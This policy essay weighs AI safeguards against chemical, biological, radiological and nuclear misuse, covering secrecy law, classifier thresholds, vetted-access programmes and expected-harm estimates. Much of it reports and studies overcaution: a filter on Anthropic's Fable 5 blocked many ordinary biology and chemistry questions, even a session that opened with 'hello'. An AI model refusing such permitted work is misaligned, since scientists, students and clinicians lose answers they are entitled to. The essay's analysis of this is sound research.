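President Trump's June 2026 order lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but companies can decline, as AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported. The order selects models for their cyber capabilities, so it does not guarantee tests for nuclear risks.

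### Is secrecy a substitute for a nuclear threshold?

Secrecy law could already provide enough precaution against nuclear risk. It applies to every American developer, including those without a frontier safety framework, and it doesn't depend on a model reaching a threshold. The government can prosecute violations, and its experts know which answers are dangerous. If secrecy law is enough, it matters little that OpenAI and Anthropic have no nuclear threshold of their own.

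Secrecy law can be enforced only if somebody recognises a secret. The government could act against *The Progressive* because the editors had sent the article to the Department of Energy. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, and the department does not receive a copy. Foreign developers are also largely beyond the law's reach. A ban on disclosing secrets also does not settle whether a company should release a model that might disclose them.

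Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the precautions work. Anthropic's announcement gives no results from the year of NNSA testing, so readers cannot tell how often Claude gave dangerous answers or whether newer models do better. The executive summary of Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons among the areas tested, but not nuclear weapons. Nuclear testing may have continued without publicity, or the company may now consider it less important.

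A recent cybersecurity test shows how confusing such partial information can be. Senator Mark Warner said in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official later told AP that the model had found weaknesses within hours, but could not necessarily have exploited them in that time. The public cannot check which account is closer to the truth.

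The government's commercial ties with the companies add to the need for outside checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Full publication would be a mistake in the nuclear field, because it could show a weapons programme which model to use and what to ask.

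A developer could still set a nuclear threshold without learning any secrets. It could promise not to release a model until NNSA had said whether the model passed, and publish which version NNSA tested, how long the testing took and whether the developer changed its safeguards afterwards. If a model failed, the developer could fix the problem before announcing the failure. Open-weight models would have to be tested before release, because once the weights were public, announcing a failure would help attackers and nobody could withdraw the model.

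## What refusals cost chemistry, medicine and nuclear science

Any safeguard that withholds answers from attackers also withholds some from people with ordinary reasons to ask. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which gave the public most of the abilities of its restricted Mythos 5 model but had a filter that blocked almost every question about biology. The release produced the best public evidence of how a broad filter hinders legitimate work, mostly in biology but also in chemistry.

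### Why rare misuse makes filters expensive

A filter of this kind is usually a classifier, which gives each request and answer a score. Under the safeguards Anthropic planned in 2024, one classifier would update its score while the model was writing, and slower ones would analyze the conversation afterwards. The developer picks a cut-off, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

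Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send 10 million requests and 10 of them come from people planning an attack. The filter catches 90 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would block 9 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,100 harmless requests for each malicious one. As in the nuclear classifier example, nearly everyone the filter blocks is innocent because harmless requests are so much more common. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the filter could wrongly block only about one in a million harmless requests.

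An average rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. Chemistry questions might make up 1 percent of the 10 million requests, or 100,000. If all the wrong blocks fell on them, the filter would wrongly block 10 percent of chemistry questions and no others. A toxicologist who asked 20 chemistry questions a day would then be wrongly blocked at least once on 88 percent of days.

### People whose ordinary questions look dangerous

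Toxicologists study how poisons harm the body, and some pesticide chemists work with compounds that attack the same enzyme as nerve agents. Process-safety engineers estimate how far a toxic cloud would travel if a tank leaked, and emergency planners use those estimates to decide which streets to evacuate and how much antidote hospitals should hold. The engineers and planners work to prevent another disaster like Bhopal or to limit its death toll, so a filter that blocks their questions weakens a defence that exists outside the model.

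Nuclear medicine staff give patients radioactive drugs, and radiotherapy teams plan doses that would be very dangerous in the wrong place. Radiation safety officers need to know what to do about a lost source. Reactor engineers routinely ask about enrichment and chain reactions. Arms-control analysts probably ask the questions closest to a weapon designer's, since they have to work out how many weapons a stockpile such as Iran's could supply.

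Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

### What Fable 5 blocked

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, gave Fable 5 a set of 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for AI models, with 15 questions from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, while Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, answered all 120. Because there were so few questions, the table also gives the range in which the true rate probably lies.

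| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 | Probable range of the true rate | Blocked by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% | 0 of 45 |

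The overall rate of 36 percent means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The differences between subjects are more informative. One of the blocked chemistry questions asked why infrared spectroscopy is useful for studying organic molecules, and another asked how many phases can coexist in a three-component mixture. The test's stated main finding is a higher rate for high-school biology than for virology, but with 15 questions per subject, chance could produce that gap about one time in ten.

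The test used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects instead of a random sample, and none of the subjects was radiology or nuclear engineering. It ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block appeared as an error that could halt a larger automated job.

Users' complaints fit the test results. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation's global health division, reported that the filter switched him to an older model at the start of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". The Register put the number of users at 18 to 30 million, so a filter that wrongly blocked one user in a thousand would affect 18,000 to 30,000 people.

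Researchers also objected to the policy itself. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, but pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash when it emerged that the company would send biological and chemical research questions to an earlier model. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's blog, an anonymous biologist argued that the company was making strong claims about biological danger with little public evidence of biological competence. The biologist feared that governments would respond with rules that held back new treatments, and warned that filters like Fable's would block undergraduate coursework and people's questions about their own health.

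Narrower filters drew complaints too. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counted more than 30 reports in April 2026 of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model flagging apparently harmless content, including work in computational structural biology. The reports were posted on GitHub, a site for software developers. Radiographers and pesticide chemists are much less likely to complain there, so the shortage of complaints from their fields is weak evidence that filters don't affect their work.

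### How Anthropic narrowed the filter

Anthropic had expected many false positives. It divides requests into harmful, dual-use and benign ones, and it also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. A broad filter let it release the model to everyone else immediately instead of waiting weeks or months for a more precise one. It accepted the burden on biologists because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This reasoning applies less well to chemistry, where the worst attack would do much less harm.

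In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment and retrained it. It says this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent. A month later, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement as 85 percent fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure is broader, because it covers all biology-related switches, including those Anthropic wanted.

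Neither announcement gives the share of requests that the filter still blocks. In the outside test, it blocked 100 percent of high-school biology questions. If that rate fell by 85 percent, about one question in seven would still be blocked. The true figure could be lower, since Anthropic aimed the changes at education and everyday health.

Fable 5 kept sending questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Claude Opus 5. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called the change "a rewrite, not a removal". Toxicology questions are rerouted because of Anthropic's biology safeguards, so precautions against pathogens also limit chemists who study poisons. Anthropic told scientists the same month that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to its Opus-class models for now.

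A researcher whose request is sent to a weaker model loses less than one who gets no answer. In Anthropic's own tests on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks that models carry out on a computer, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent and Opus 5 scored 29.0 percent. Judging by those scores, a chemist whose requests all went to Opus 5 would have had a model that succeeded little more than half as often as Fable 5.1.

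Most scientific work doesn't trigger the filter, though. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares two versions of one model, the public Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2, which scored 74.6 and 75.3 percent on the same test. Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards, but the gap is smaller than the margin of error reported for Fable 5.1. The safeguards therefore reduce performance little on average, even if they greatly hinder a few specialists.

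### A narrower filter for chemistry

With Opus 5, Anthropic blocks only the most serious chemical weapons content and monitors the rest, which is much easier on legitimate users. A toxicologist who asks how a pesticide affects the nerves should get an answer, and the company can look into a worrying pattern of questions later. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says the company may warn users, limit their use or close their accounts if it suspects a violation. It adds that a block alone does not mean a user has broken the rules.

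But monitoring may detect an attacker too late, because an answer can't be taken back once it has been given. Monitoring works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long time and the harm from a missed case has a limit. Both conditions fit an amateur chemist better than a skilled biologist who needs one piece of advice about a contagious disease.

The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA labels conversations, so its false alarms, such as flagging news discussions, don't necessarily stop anyone from getting an answer.

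### Vetted access for scientists

A developer can also keep a broad filter and exempt people it has checked. In 2024 Anthropic planned to judge applicants on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, now gives approved professionals access to Mythos models with safeguards designed for research and development. All other safeguards stay in place. In September 2026 only some US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which may concern companies with unpublished compounds.

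Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for an exemption.

OpenAI has several routes of its own:

- OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations its mainline models for life-science work. Applicants must describe their organisation and what they plan to do.
- OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.
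- GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-science model, has been available worldwide to eligible organisations since September 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Before that it was a research preview.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement to request the model, and laboratories at US universities can apply under a separate plan. Buying a subscription does not give access.

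Vetting mainly helps people who belong to an institution. A student, a retired chemist or a doctor in a small clinic abroad would struggle to qualify for most of these programmes. The programmes are designed for the life sciences, apart from a separate Anthropic programme for cybersecurity. A toxicologist at a drug company might qualify, but a process-safety engineer at a chlorine plant or a reactor engineer has no obvious route. If a developer widened its chemical or nuclear filters to match its biology filter, these people would face the restrictions with no clear way to get an exemption.

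Vetting can also let in the wrong person. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. He would probably have passed most institutional checks. This risk is smaller for a chemical agent than for a contagious disease, so vetting could reasonably be lighter for chemists.

### Are chemical and nuclear refusals mostly waste?

Whether refusals are worthwhile depends on more than the ratio of 1,100 blocked requests to one caught, which makes them look wasteful in every domain. Suppose the broad filter above replaces a narrow one that catches 5 of the 10 malicious requests and wrongly blocks 100 harmless ones. The broad filter catches four more malicious requests and blocks 9,900 more harmless ones, or about 2,500 for each extra catch. If each wrong block costs $10 of somebody's time, each extra catch costs about $25,000.

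If preventing a death is worth $10 million, this cost is justified when stopping one malicious request saves at least 0.0025 lives on average. The table converts that threshold into the smallest reduction in the chance of an attack that would justify the broad filter, both at the assumed rate of misuse and at a rate a thousand times lower.

| Malicious requests | Cost of each extra catch | Attack that would kill 50 | Pandemic that would kill a million |
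|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $25,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400 million |
| 1 in a billion | $25 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400,000 |

The broad filter is easy to justify against a pandemic in both rows. Against a poisoning, it could pass the test in the top row but would probably fail it in the bottom row. The $10 figure is a guess, and it may be far too low if scientists give up on the tool after being blocked.

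The table also relies on the assumption that a refusal stops the attacker. This is doubtful in chemistry, where novices in Gupta's trial wrote plans that were not materially better with the model than with the internet alone. It is even more doubtful for someone who wants a nuclear weapon but has no fissile material. The claim that refusals in these fields are mostly waste is therefore more persuasive about how little good they do than about how much harm they do.

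Defenders of refusals can argue that a narrow filter does so little harm that even a small benefit justifies it. Anthropic (2025) described the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks. Opus 4.8, which had the same level of protection (ASL-3), answered all 120 questions in the outside test, including the 15 on chemistry and the 15 on virology, so its true rate of wrongly blocking such questions is probably below 3 percent. Both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 came under Anthropic's rules for chemical and biological weapons, so a developer can take a risk seriously without blocking a student's homework.

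This is good evidence about students but much weaker evidence about specialists, whose questions come closer to the boundary than exam questions do. The complaint about structural biology involved an Opus model. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 5 some of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models, but that result is for its safety rules in general, not for chemistry specifically.

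For chemistry, a narrow filter is better justified than a broad one. Blocking material that has no legitimate use barely affects toxicologists or plant engineers, and monitoring provides some protection against misuse of the rest. Extending the filter to ordinary toxicology would probably do more harm than good, unless new trials found that models help attackers much more than Gupta's did.

Nuclear refusals probably hinder less legitimate work in total than chemical ones, because fewer people ask about reactors than about chemicals. But they also prevent less misuse, since states can use other models. A narrow filter on weapon design, with monitoring for the rest, would avoid refusing reactor engineers and most arms-control analysts.

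The claim that refusals are wasteful is weakest for radiological weapons, the one domain in which Gupta's trial confirmed material uplift. But hospitals use radiation every day, so a broad filter would also do the most damage there. The developer that retrained its model after the trial could find out whether the fix hindered radiotherapy staff by measuring how often the updated filter blocked them.

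## Frequency against severity, and what each kind of bar gets wrong

How much precaution a field deserves depends partly on how many deaths a developer should expect from it each year. That number is the product of how often attacks happen and how many people each one kills on average, and the four weapon classes differ widely in both.

### Two deaths a year against a thousand

Expected harm is the yearly probability of an attack multiplied by the deaths it would cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chemical attack happens once in 10 years and kills 20 people, while a deliberate pandemic happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10 million. The expected harm is 2 deaths a year from the chemical attack and 1,000 from the pandemic. The pandemic is the greater danger unless its yearly probability is below 1 in 5 million (2 divided by 10 million).

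People living through those years would get the opposite impression. Most years would have no deaths from either cause, and chemical attacks would cause the deaths in 99.9 percent of the years that had any. A typical century would have about ten chemical attacks, with 200 deaths in total, and only a 1 percent chance of a pandemic.

A historical average is therefore bound to be badly wrong about the rarer danger. After a century without a pandemic, the average is zero, but after a century with one, it is 100,000 deaths a year, a hundred times the true figure. Quiet years are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. After 50 of them, the yearly probability could still be as high as 6 percent, because a 6 percent risk leaves about a 1 in 20 chance of 50 quiet years in a row. Ruling out a probability of 1 in 5 million by the same standard would take 15 million quiet years.

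The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* says that Britain has never had a large-scale deliberate CBRN incident. It describes two smaller ones, the Litvinenko poisoning of 2006 and the Salisbury attack of 2018, which later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. The average of two deaths in 20 years is accurate, but it is no guide to the catastrophic biological and nuclear scenarios in the same entry.

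The same shortage of events makes forecasts hard to check. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that checking predictions of rare events against the past reveals little about how good the predictions are.

### Forecasts of an epidemic that people cause

The probability can't be worked out from the historical record, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change in 13 scenarios about AI.

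The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The influenza estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Because the 0.4 percent assumes both safeguards, it doesn't show how much refusals would achieve alone.

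According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but the researchers then found that it already had.

The institute's next survey was about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI did not significantly help novices finish the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the novices with AI to finish, but 5.2 percent did. The virologists' median was furthest off, at 40 percent, and the superforecasters' was closest, at 16 percent. Specialists had thus underestimated how soon AI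 would do well on a written test but overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab.

These 77 people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time one that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's result, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The answers also moved closer together, but the forecasters had by then seen one another's estimates, which can produce agreement without better evidence.

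The two surveys are hard to reconcile. By the time of the later one, AI had already reached the test performance that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5 percent, yet the median estimate was still 0.3 percent. The panels and definitions differed, so the surveys may not contradict each other. But the gap suggests that people estimate a higher risk when asked about a hypothetical AI capability than they do once AI has reached it. A developer that relied on the 1.5 percent figure should allow for this tendency.

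Both surveys probably overstate the risk of an attack, because "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents in Parry's survey and presumably in the earlier one.

### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, considered only deliberate epidemics started by one to five people without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation. He multiplied six estimates: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share the police or other defences would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. His central estimate for deaths was 2.5 million.

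He estimated that, without further help from AI, such an epidemic had a 0.15 percent chance of happening each year. He then imagined AI that coached users in laboratory work and planning, with no new safeguards. He assumed this would raise the share of people with a science degree who could make a virus from 1 percent to 11 percent, and double the share of those people who would try. The yearly probability rose to about 1 percent. The assumption about motive is harder to check, since nobody has measured how many people would attack if they could.

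Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The table compares the forecasts. For the two surveys, expected deaths are the median probability multiplied by 100,000, the smallest death toll that counts. These figures are therefore probably too low.

| Forecast | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, baseline | 0.3% | At least 300 |
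| Forecasting Research Institute, if AI matches the best virologists | 1.5% | At least 1,500 |
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | 0.2% | About 200 |
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| Righetti, with AI coaching | 1.0% | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Righetti's reviewers, with AI coaching | 0.6% | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The 90 percent uncertainty ranges are very lopsided. If the true figure is as likely to be ten times higher than 2,000 as ten times lower, the average is well above 2,000. By a rough calculation from Righetti's baseline range, it is about 8,000. A developer that wants to minimise expected deaths should use that average, which depends mostly on the worst cases.

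Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The comparison is loose because that definition requires "hundreds of billions" and refers to the size of a harm, whereas Righetti's figure is an annual average that includes many years in which nothing happens.

In a 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters, 89 of them superforecasters, considered much larger disasters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*, by Williams and the institute, reports estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 0.8 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among biorisk experts. Even 0.8 percent comes to about 0.01 percent a year, and a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the expected harm is around 80,000 deaths a year. On these figures,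 the rarest outcome contributes more expected deaths than all the others.

The tournament's biorisk experts expected more biological attacks that killed at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that killed at least 100,000. So which group looks more worried depends on the minimum death toll a developer sets.

### How sensitive the ranking is

START's database records 546 known deaths from CBRN agents between 1990 and 2024, or about 16 a year, and most of the attacks were chemical. Expected deaths from a biological epidemic would fall below that rate only if its yearly probability were less than about 1 in 6,000 (for an epidemic that killed 100,000 people) or 1 in 150,000 (for one that killed 2.5 million). A quarter of the forecasters in Parry's survey gave 1 in 20,000 or less. At 1 in 20,000, expected deaths would be below the recorded rate for the smaller epidemic and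 above it for the larger one. The dispute is therefore as much about severity as about probability.

START's record leaves out attacks by governments. Rough figures for Iraq's war with Iran, Kurdistan and Ghouta total more than 25,000 deaths since 1980, or over 500 a year, which is more than the lowest estimates for biology. But a developer's bar should depend on how many deaths its model would add, and safeguards on a chatbot would not have saved these victims, because the governments had their own chemists.

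### No comparable forecasts for the other domains

Nobody seems to have published a comparable forecast of what AI adds to chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks. Earlier surveys don't cover AI. In a 2005 survey by US Senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 percent, or about 13 percent a year. A single figure for all four classes cannot help a developer decide which needs the strictest bar. Righetti also notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions, so a forecast for each domain might not settle much either.

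The UK government compares CBRN attacks with other dangers in a public register that scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) says that biological risks "regularly top" the register. Natural pandemics contribute a lot to that ranking, and AI refusals can't prevent them.

The scoring also hides the differences in severity that matter most here. In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, the highest impact score for fatalities, 5, starts just above 1,000 deaths, so a chemical attack that killed 1,200 people and a pandemic that killed 200,000 would get the same score.

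Officials also group the most sensitive risks, including CBRN attacks, and plot each group at its members' average score. Suppose a group contained two equally likely scenarios, one with 100 deaths (a score of 3) and one with 100,000 (a score of 5). The average score would be 4, which stands for 201 to 1,000 deaths, but the average number of deaths would be about 50,000.

Likelihoods also need care when they cover different periods. According to The Record, an earlier edition of the UK's National Risk Register gave a larger-scale CBRN attack a 1 to 5 percent chance and a pandemic a 5 to 25 percent chance. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. If the earlier edition used the same periods, the yearly chances were about 0.5 to 2.5 percent for the attack and 1 to 5.6 percent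 for the pandemic. The pandemic would then be about twice as likely as the attack in a given year, rather than five times as likely.

The register is meant to help ambulance services and local councils prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, and none of this makes it a bad tool for that. But an AI developer that borrowed its method would lose most of the information about severity.

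### Testing the designs on five invented models

Suppose a developer has five models, each of which makes one kind of attack more frequent. The pandemic and the chemical attack are the same as in the earlier example. Without AI, an anthrax attack happens once in 20 years and kills 20 people, and a dirty bomb goes off once in 1,000 years and causes 1,500 deaths, which is Sandia's higher estimate for an evacuation. Suppose also that safeguards are justified when they would prevent at least 10 deaths a year.

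The developer could set its bars in several ways:

- One high bar: it adds safeguards if a model makes any attack at least twice as frequent.
- One low bar: it adds safeguards if a model makes any attack at least 10 percent more frequent.
- Biology as the indicator: it uses the low bar, but tests only biology, and the result decides for chemistry too. Radiological weapons have no bar.
- Separate bars: each domain's bar is the point at which a model adds 10 deaths a year. That is a 1 percent increase for biology, a sixfold increase for chemistry and roughly an eightfold increase for dirty bombs.
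- A split by contagion: the bar is a 1 percent increase for contagious diseases and a sixfold increase for everything else.

| What the model does | Added deaths a year | One high bar | One low bar | Biology as indicator | Separate bars | Split by contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics 10% more frequent | 100 | Missed | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Anthrax attacks twice as frequent | 1 | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Correct |
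| Chemical attacks twice as frequent | 2 | False alarm | False alarm | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Chemical attacks ten times as frequent | 18 | Correct | Correct | Missed | Correct | Correct |
| Dirty bombs ten times as frequent | 13.5 | Correct | Correct | Missed | Correct | Correct |

A developer could also keep one low bar but attach different safeguards to it. The verdicts would match the "one low bar" column, but false alarms would be less burdensome. These results assume that the developer can measure what each model does, which is the main practical difficulty.

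### One bar for all four

With a single high bar, the developer makes both kinds of error, restricting a chemistry model that adds 2 deaths a year and releasing a biology model that adds 100. With a lower bar, the developer would restrict the biology model, but would also apply the same safeguards to a model that adds 0.2 deaths a year by making chemical attacks 10 percent more frequent.

A shared bar also assumes that the same uplift adds the same risk in every domain. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, against 5 percent without it. This fivefold gain only slightly more than doubled their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Nobody has made the same estimate for chemistry. A similar gain could raise the risk more there, because chemists have fewer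 stages left once they have made the agent, or less, because the internet already provides most of what they need.

Google's expected-harm bar avoids part of this problem, but it requires Google to estimate probabilities on which forecasters differ 200-fold.

For nuclear weapons, a shared bar based on novices also misses state programmes.

### Biology as the indicator for chemistry

OpenAI's current design misses models that are dangerous mainly in chemistry, and any that are dangerous mainly in the radiological domain, like the one in Gupta's trial. Its false alarms affect chemists, who face restrictions because of a model's score in another field.

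OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and its biology tests cover information for each. Magnification means growing more of an organism, which is a different skill from synthesising more of a chemical, so a model's score on that stage is little evidence of its ability in chemistry.

The design may still be the best use of a small testing team. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in 50 is dangerous only in chemistry and adds 18 deaths a year. Leaving chemistry untested would then add an average of 0.36 deaths a year per model. Moving experts from biology to chemistry would add 0.5 if it caused the team to miss a contagious-disease risk of 100 deaths a year in one model in 200. These figures are close enough that the better choice depends on how common specialised chemistry models become.

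### Separate bars

Separate bars do well in the table. They give the wrong result only for the anthrax model, which the developer judges by a bar meant for pandemics. In practice, though, using them requires measurements that nobody can make.

In Hong's trial, 6.6 percent of novices without AI completed the core tasks. If the biology bar were a 1 percent relative increase in that rate, a trial would need roughly two million people in each group to detect it. The developer cannot show that a model has crossed such a bar, so it has to decide what to assume without that evidence. For contagious diseases, a very low bar amounts to requiring safeguards unless there is good evidence that the model gives no meaningful help. A sixfold increase in chemistry is large enough to test for directly, so a developer could wait for evidence of it.

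Mistakes in setting the bar are also easier to discover for chemical risks. START recorded about eight CBRN attacks and attempts a year, most of them chemical, so a bar that was much too lax might show up in the statistics within a few years. The signal would be noisy, since the wars in Syria and Iraq alone caused a fourfold swing in the number of chemical attacks. In biology, a change from one pandemic in 10,000 years to one in 5,000 would not show up in any usable record.

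Testing models against a separate bar for each domain is expensive. Gupta and colleagues used more than 500 participants to test a single model, and companies now release new models every few weeks. A nuclear bar would also depend on government experts with access to classified information. A developer that lacked the resources to test all four domains properly might have adequate evidence for only one and miss dangerous capabilities in the other three.

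### A split by contagion

A split by contagion classifies every case in the table correctly because contagion drives the death toll. It also matches the available forecasts better than a split by discipline, because researchers have asked about epidemics and Righetti leaves out anthrax, which he says needs a separate analysis.

Its errors would come from putting capabilities on the wrong side of the line. General skill in microbiology helps with both anthrax and contagious diseases, so a developer that judged a model by its help with anthrax could apply the lenient bar and miss what the model adds to contagious diseases. If the developer put all of microbiology under the strict bar to be safe, it would raise the false alarm over anthrax again.

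A nuclear weapon can also kill very large numbers of people without spreading from person to person, so a simple split by contagion would put it under the same lenient bar as chlorine. That error matters little for terrorist groups while they have no fissile material, but it could be the most serious false negative for states. The developer would therefore need a third rule for nuclear weapons.

### One bar with different safeguards behind it

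With this design, the developer sets a low bar for every domain and varies what happens when a request crosses it. Anthropic already does something similar with Claude Opus 5, relying more on monitoring in chemistry and more on filters in biology. The false alarms in the table would still occur, but an ordinary toxicologist would hardly notice them.

False negatives then come from safeguards that are too weak. OpenAI's framework lists three grounds for believing that a malicious user won't cause severe harm: the model reliably refuses, monitoring catches the user before the harm reaches "an unacceptable scale", or only trustworthy people have access. Monitoring alone may be enough for chemistry, but it would be much too weak for a contagious disease, where one success might cause harm on that scale.

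Some safeguards cannot vary by domain. Anyone who steals a model or downloads its published weights gets its chemistry and biology capabilities together. It therefore makes sense to set a single bar for theft protection and decisions about open weights, based on the most dangerous domain. Filters, monitoring and checks on users can differ from one question to the next.

The design's weakness is that it moves much of the important judgement from the bar to the choice of safeguards. A company could announce the same bar for all four domains and quietly choose very weak measures for three of them. Outsiders could detect this only if the company published what it does in each domain and why.

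### The case for keeping the domains together

Toxins are the standard example of a risk that falls between categories. If chemical and biological risks had separate rules, a model's help with ricin might fall under neither. This is a real danger, but a written definition can deal with it. Gupta and colleagues defined toxins as biological in one line, and a developer could equally count them as chemical. If the developer chose the wrong category, the harm would still be bounded.

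The skills also overlap. Gupta's participants planned chemical and biological attacks through the same five steps, from acquiring materials to evading the authorities, so one set of tests could cover much of both. But the researchers left out one of those steps for radiological weapons, and for nuclear weapons they replaced production and deployment with moving material across a border. The overlap is therefore a reason to test chemistry and biology together, but a much weaker reason to include radiological and nuclear weapons. Chemistry and biology may still need different bars, because people with similar skills can cause very different amounts of harm.

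Defenders of a single rule also argue that it is easier to audit, because inspectors have one definition to learn and companies have fewer borderline cases to exploit. But a single rule doesn't guarantee good evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no model report met a standard set of reporting criteria for chemical and biological risks, even though companies usually treat the two as one category. A bar like Google's may even be harder to audit than four separate ones, since it doesn't show how the company weighs the domains.

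A better argument for a common rule is that attackers can change weapons. Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin while its biological programme was failing, and strict safeguards in one field might push a group towards a field with lax ones. This is a good reason to have some safeguards in every field, but a poor reason to make them equally strict, because an attacker who switches from a pandemic that would have killed 10 million people to a chemical attack that kills 20 does far less harm.
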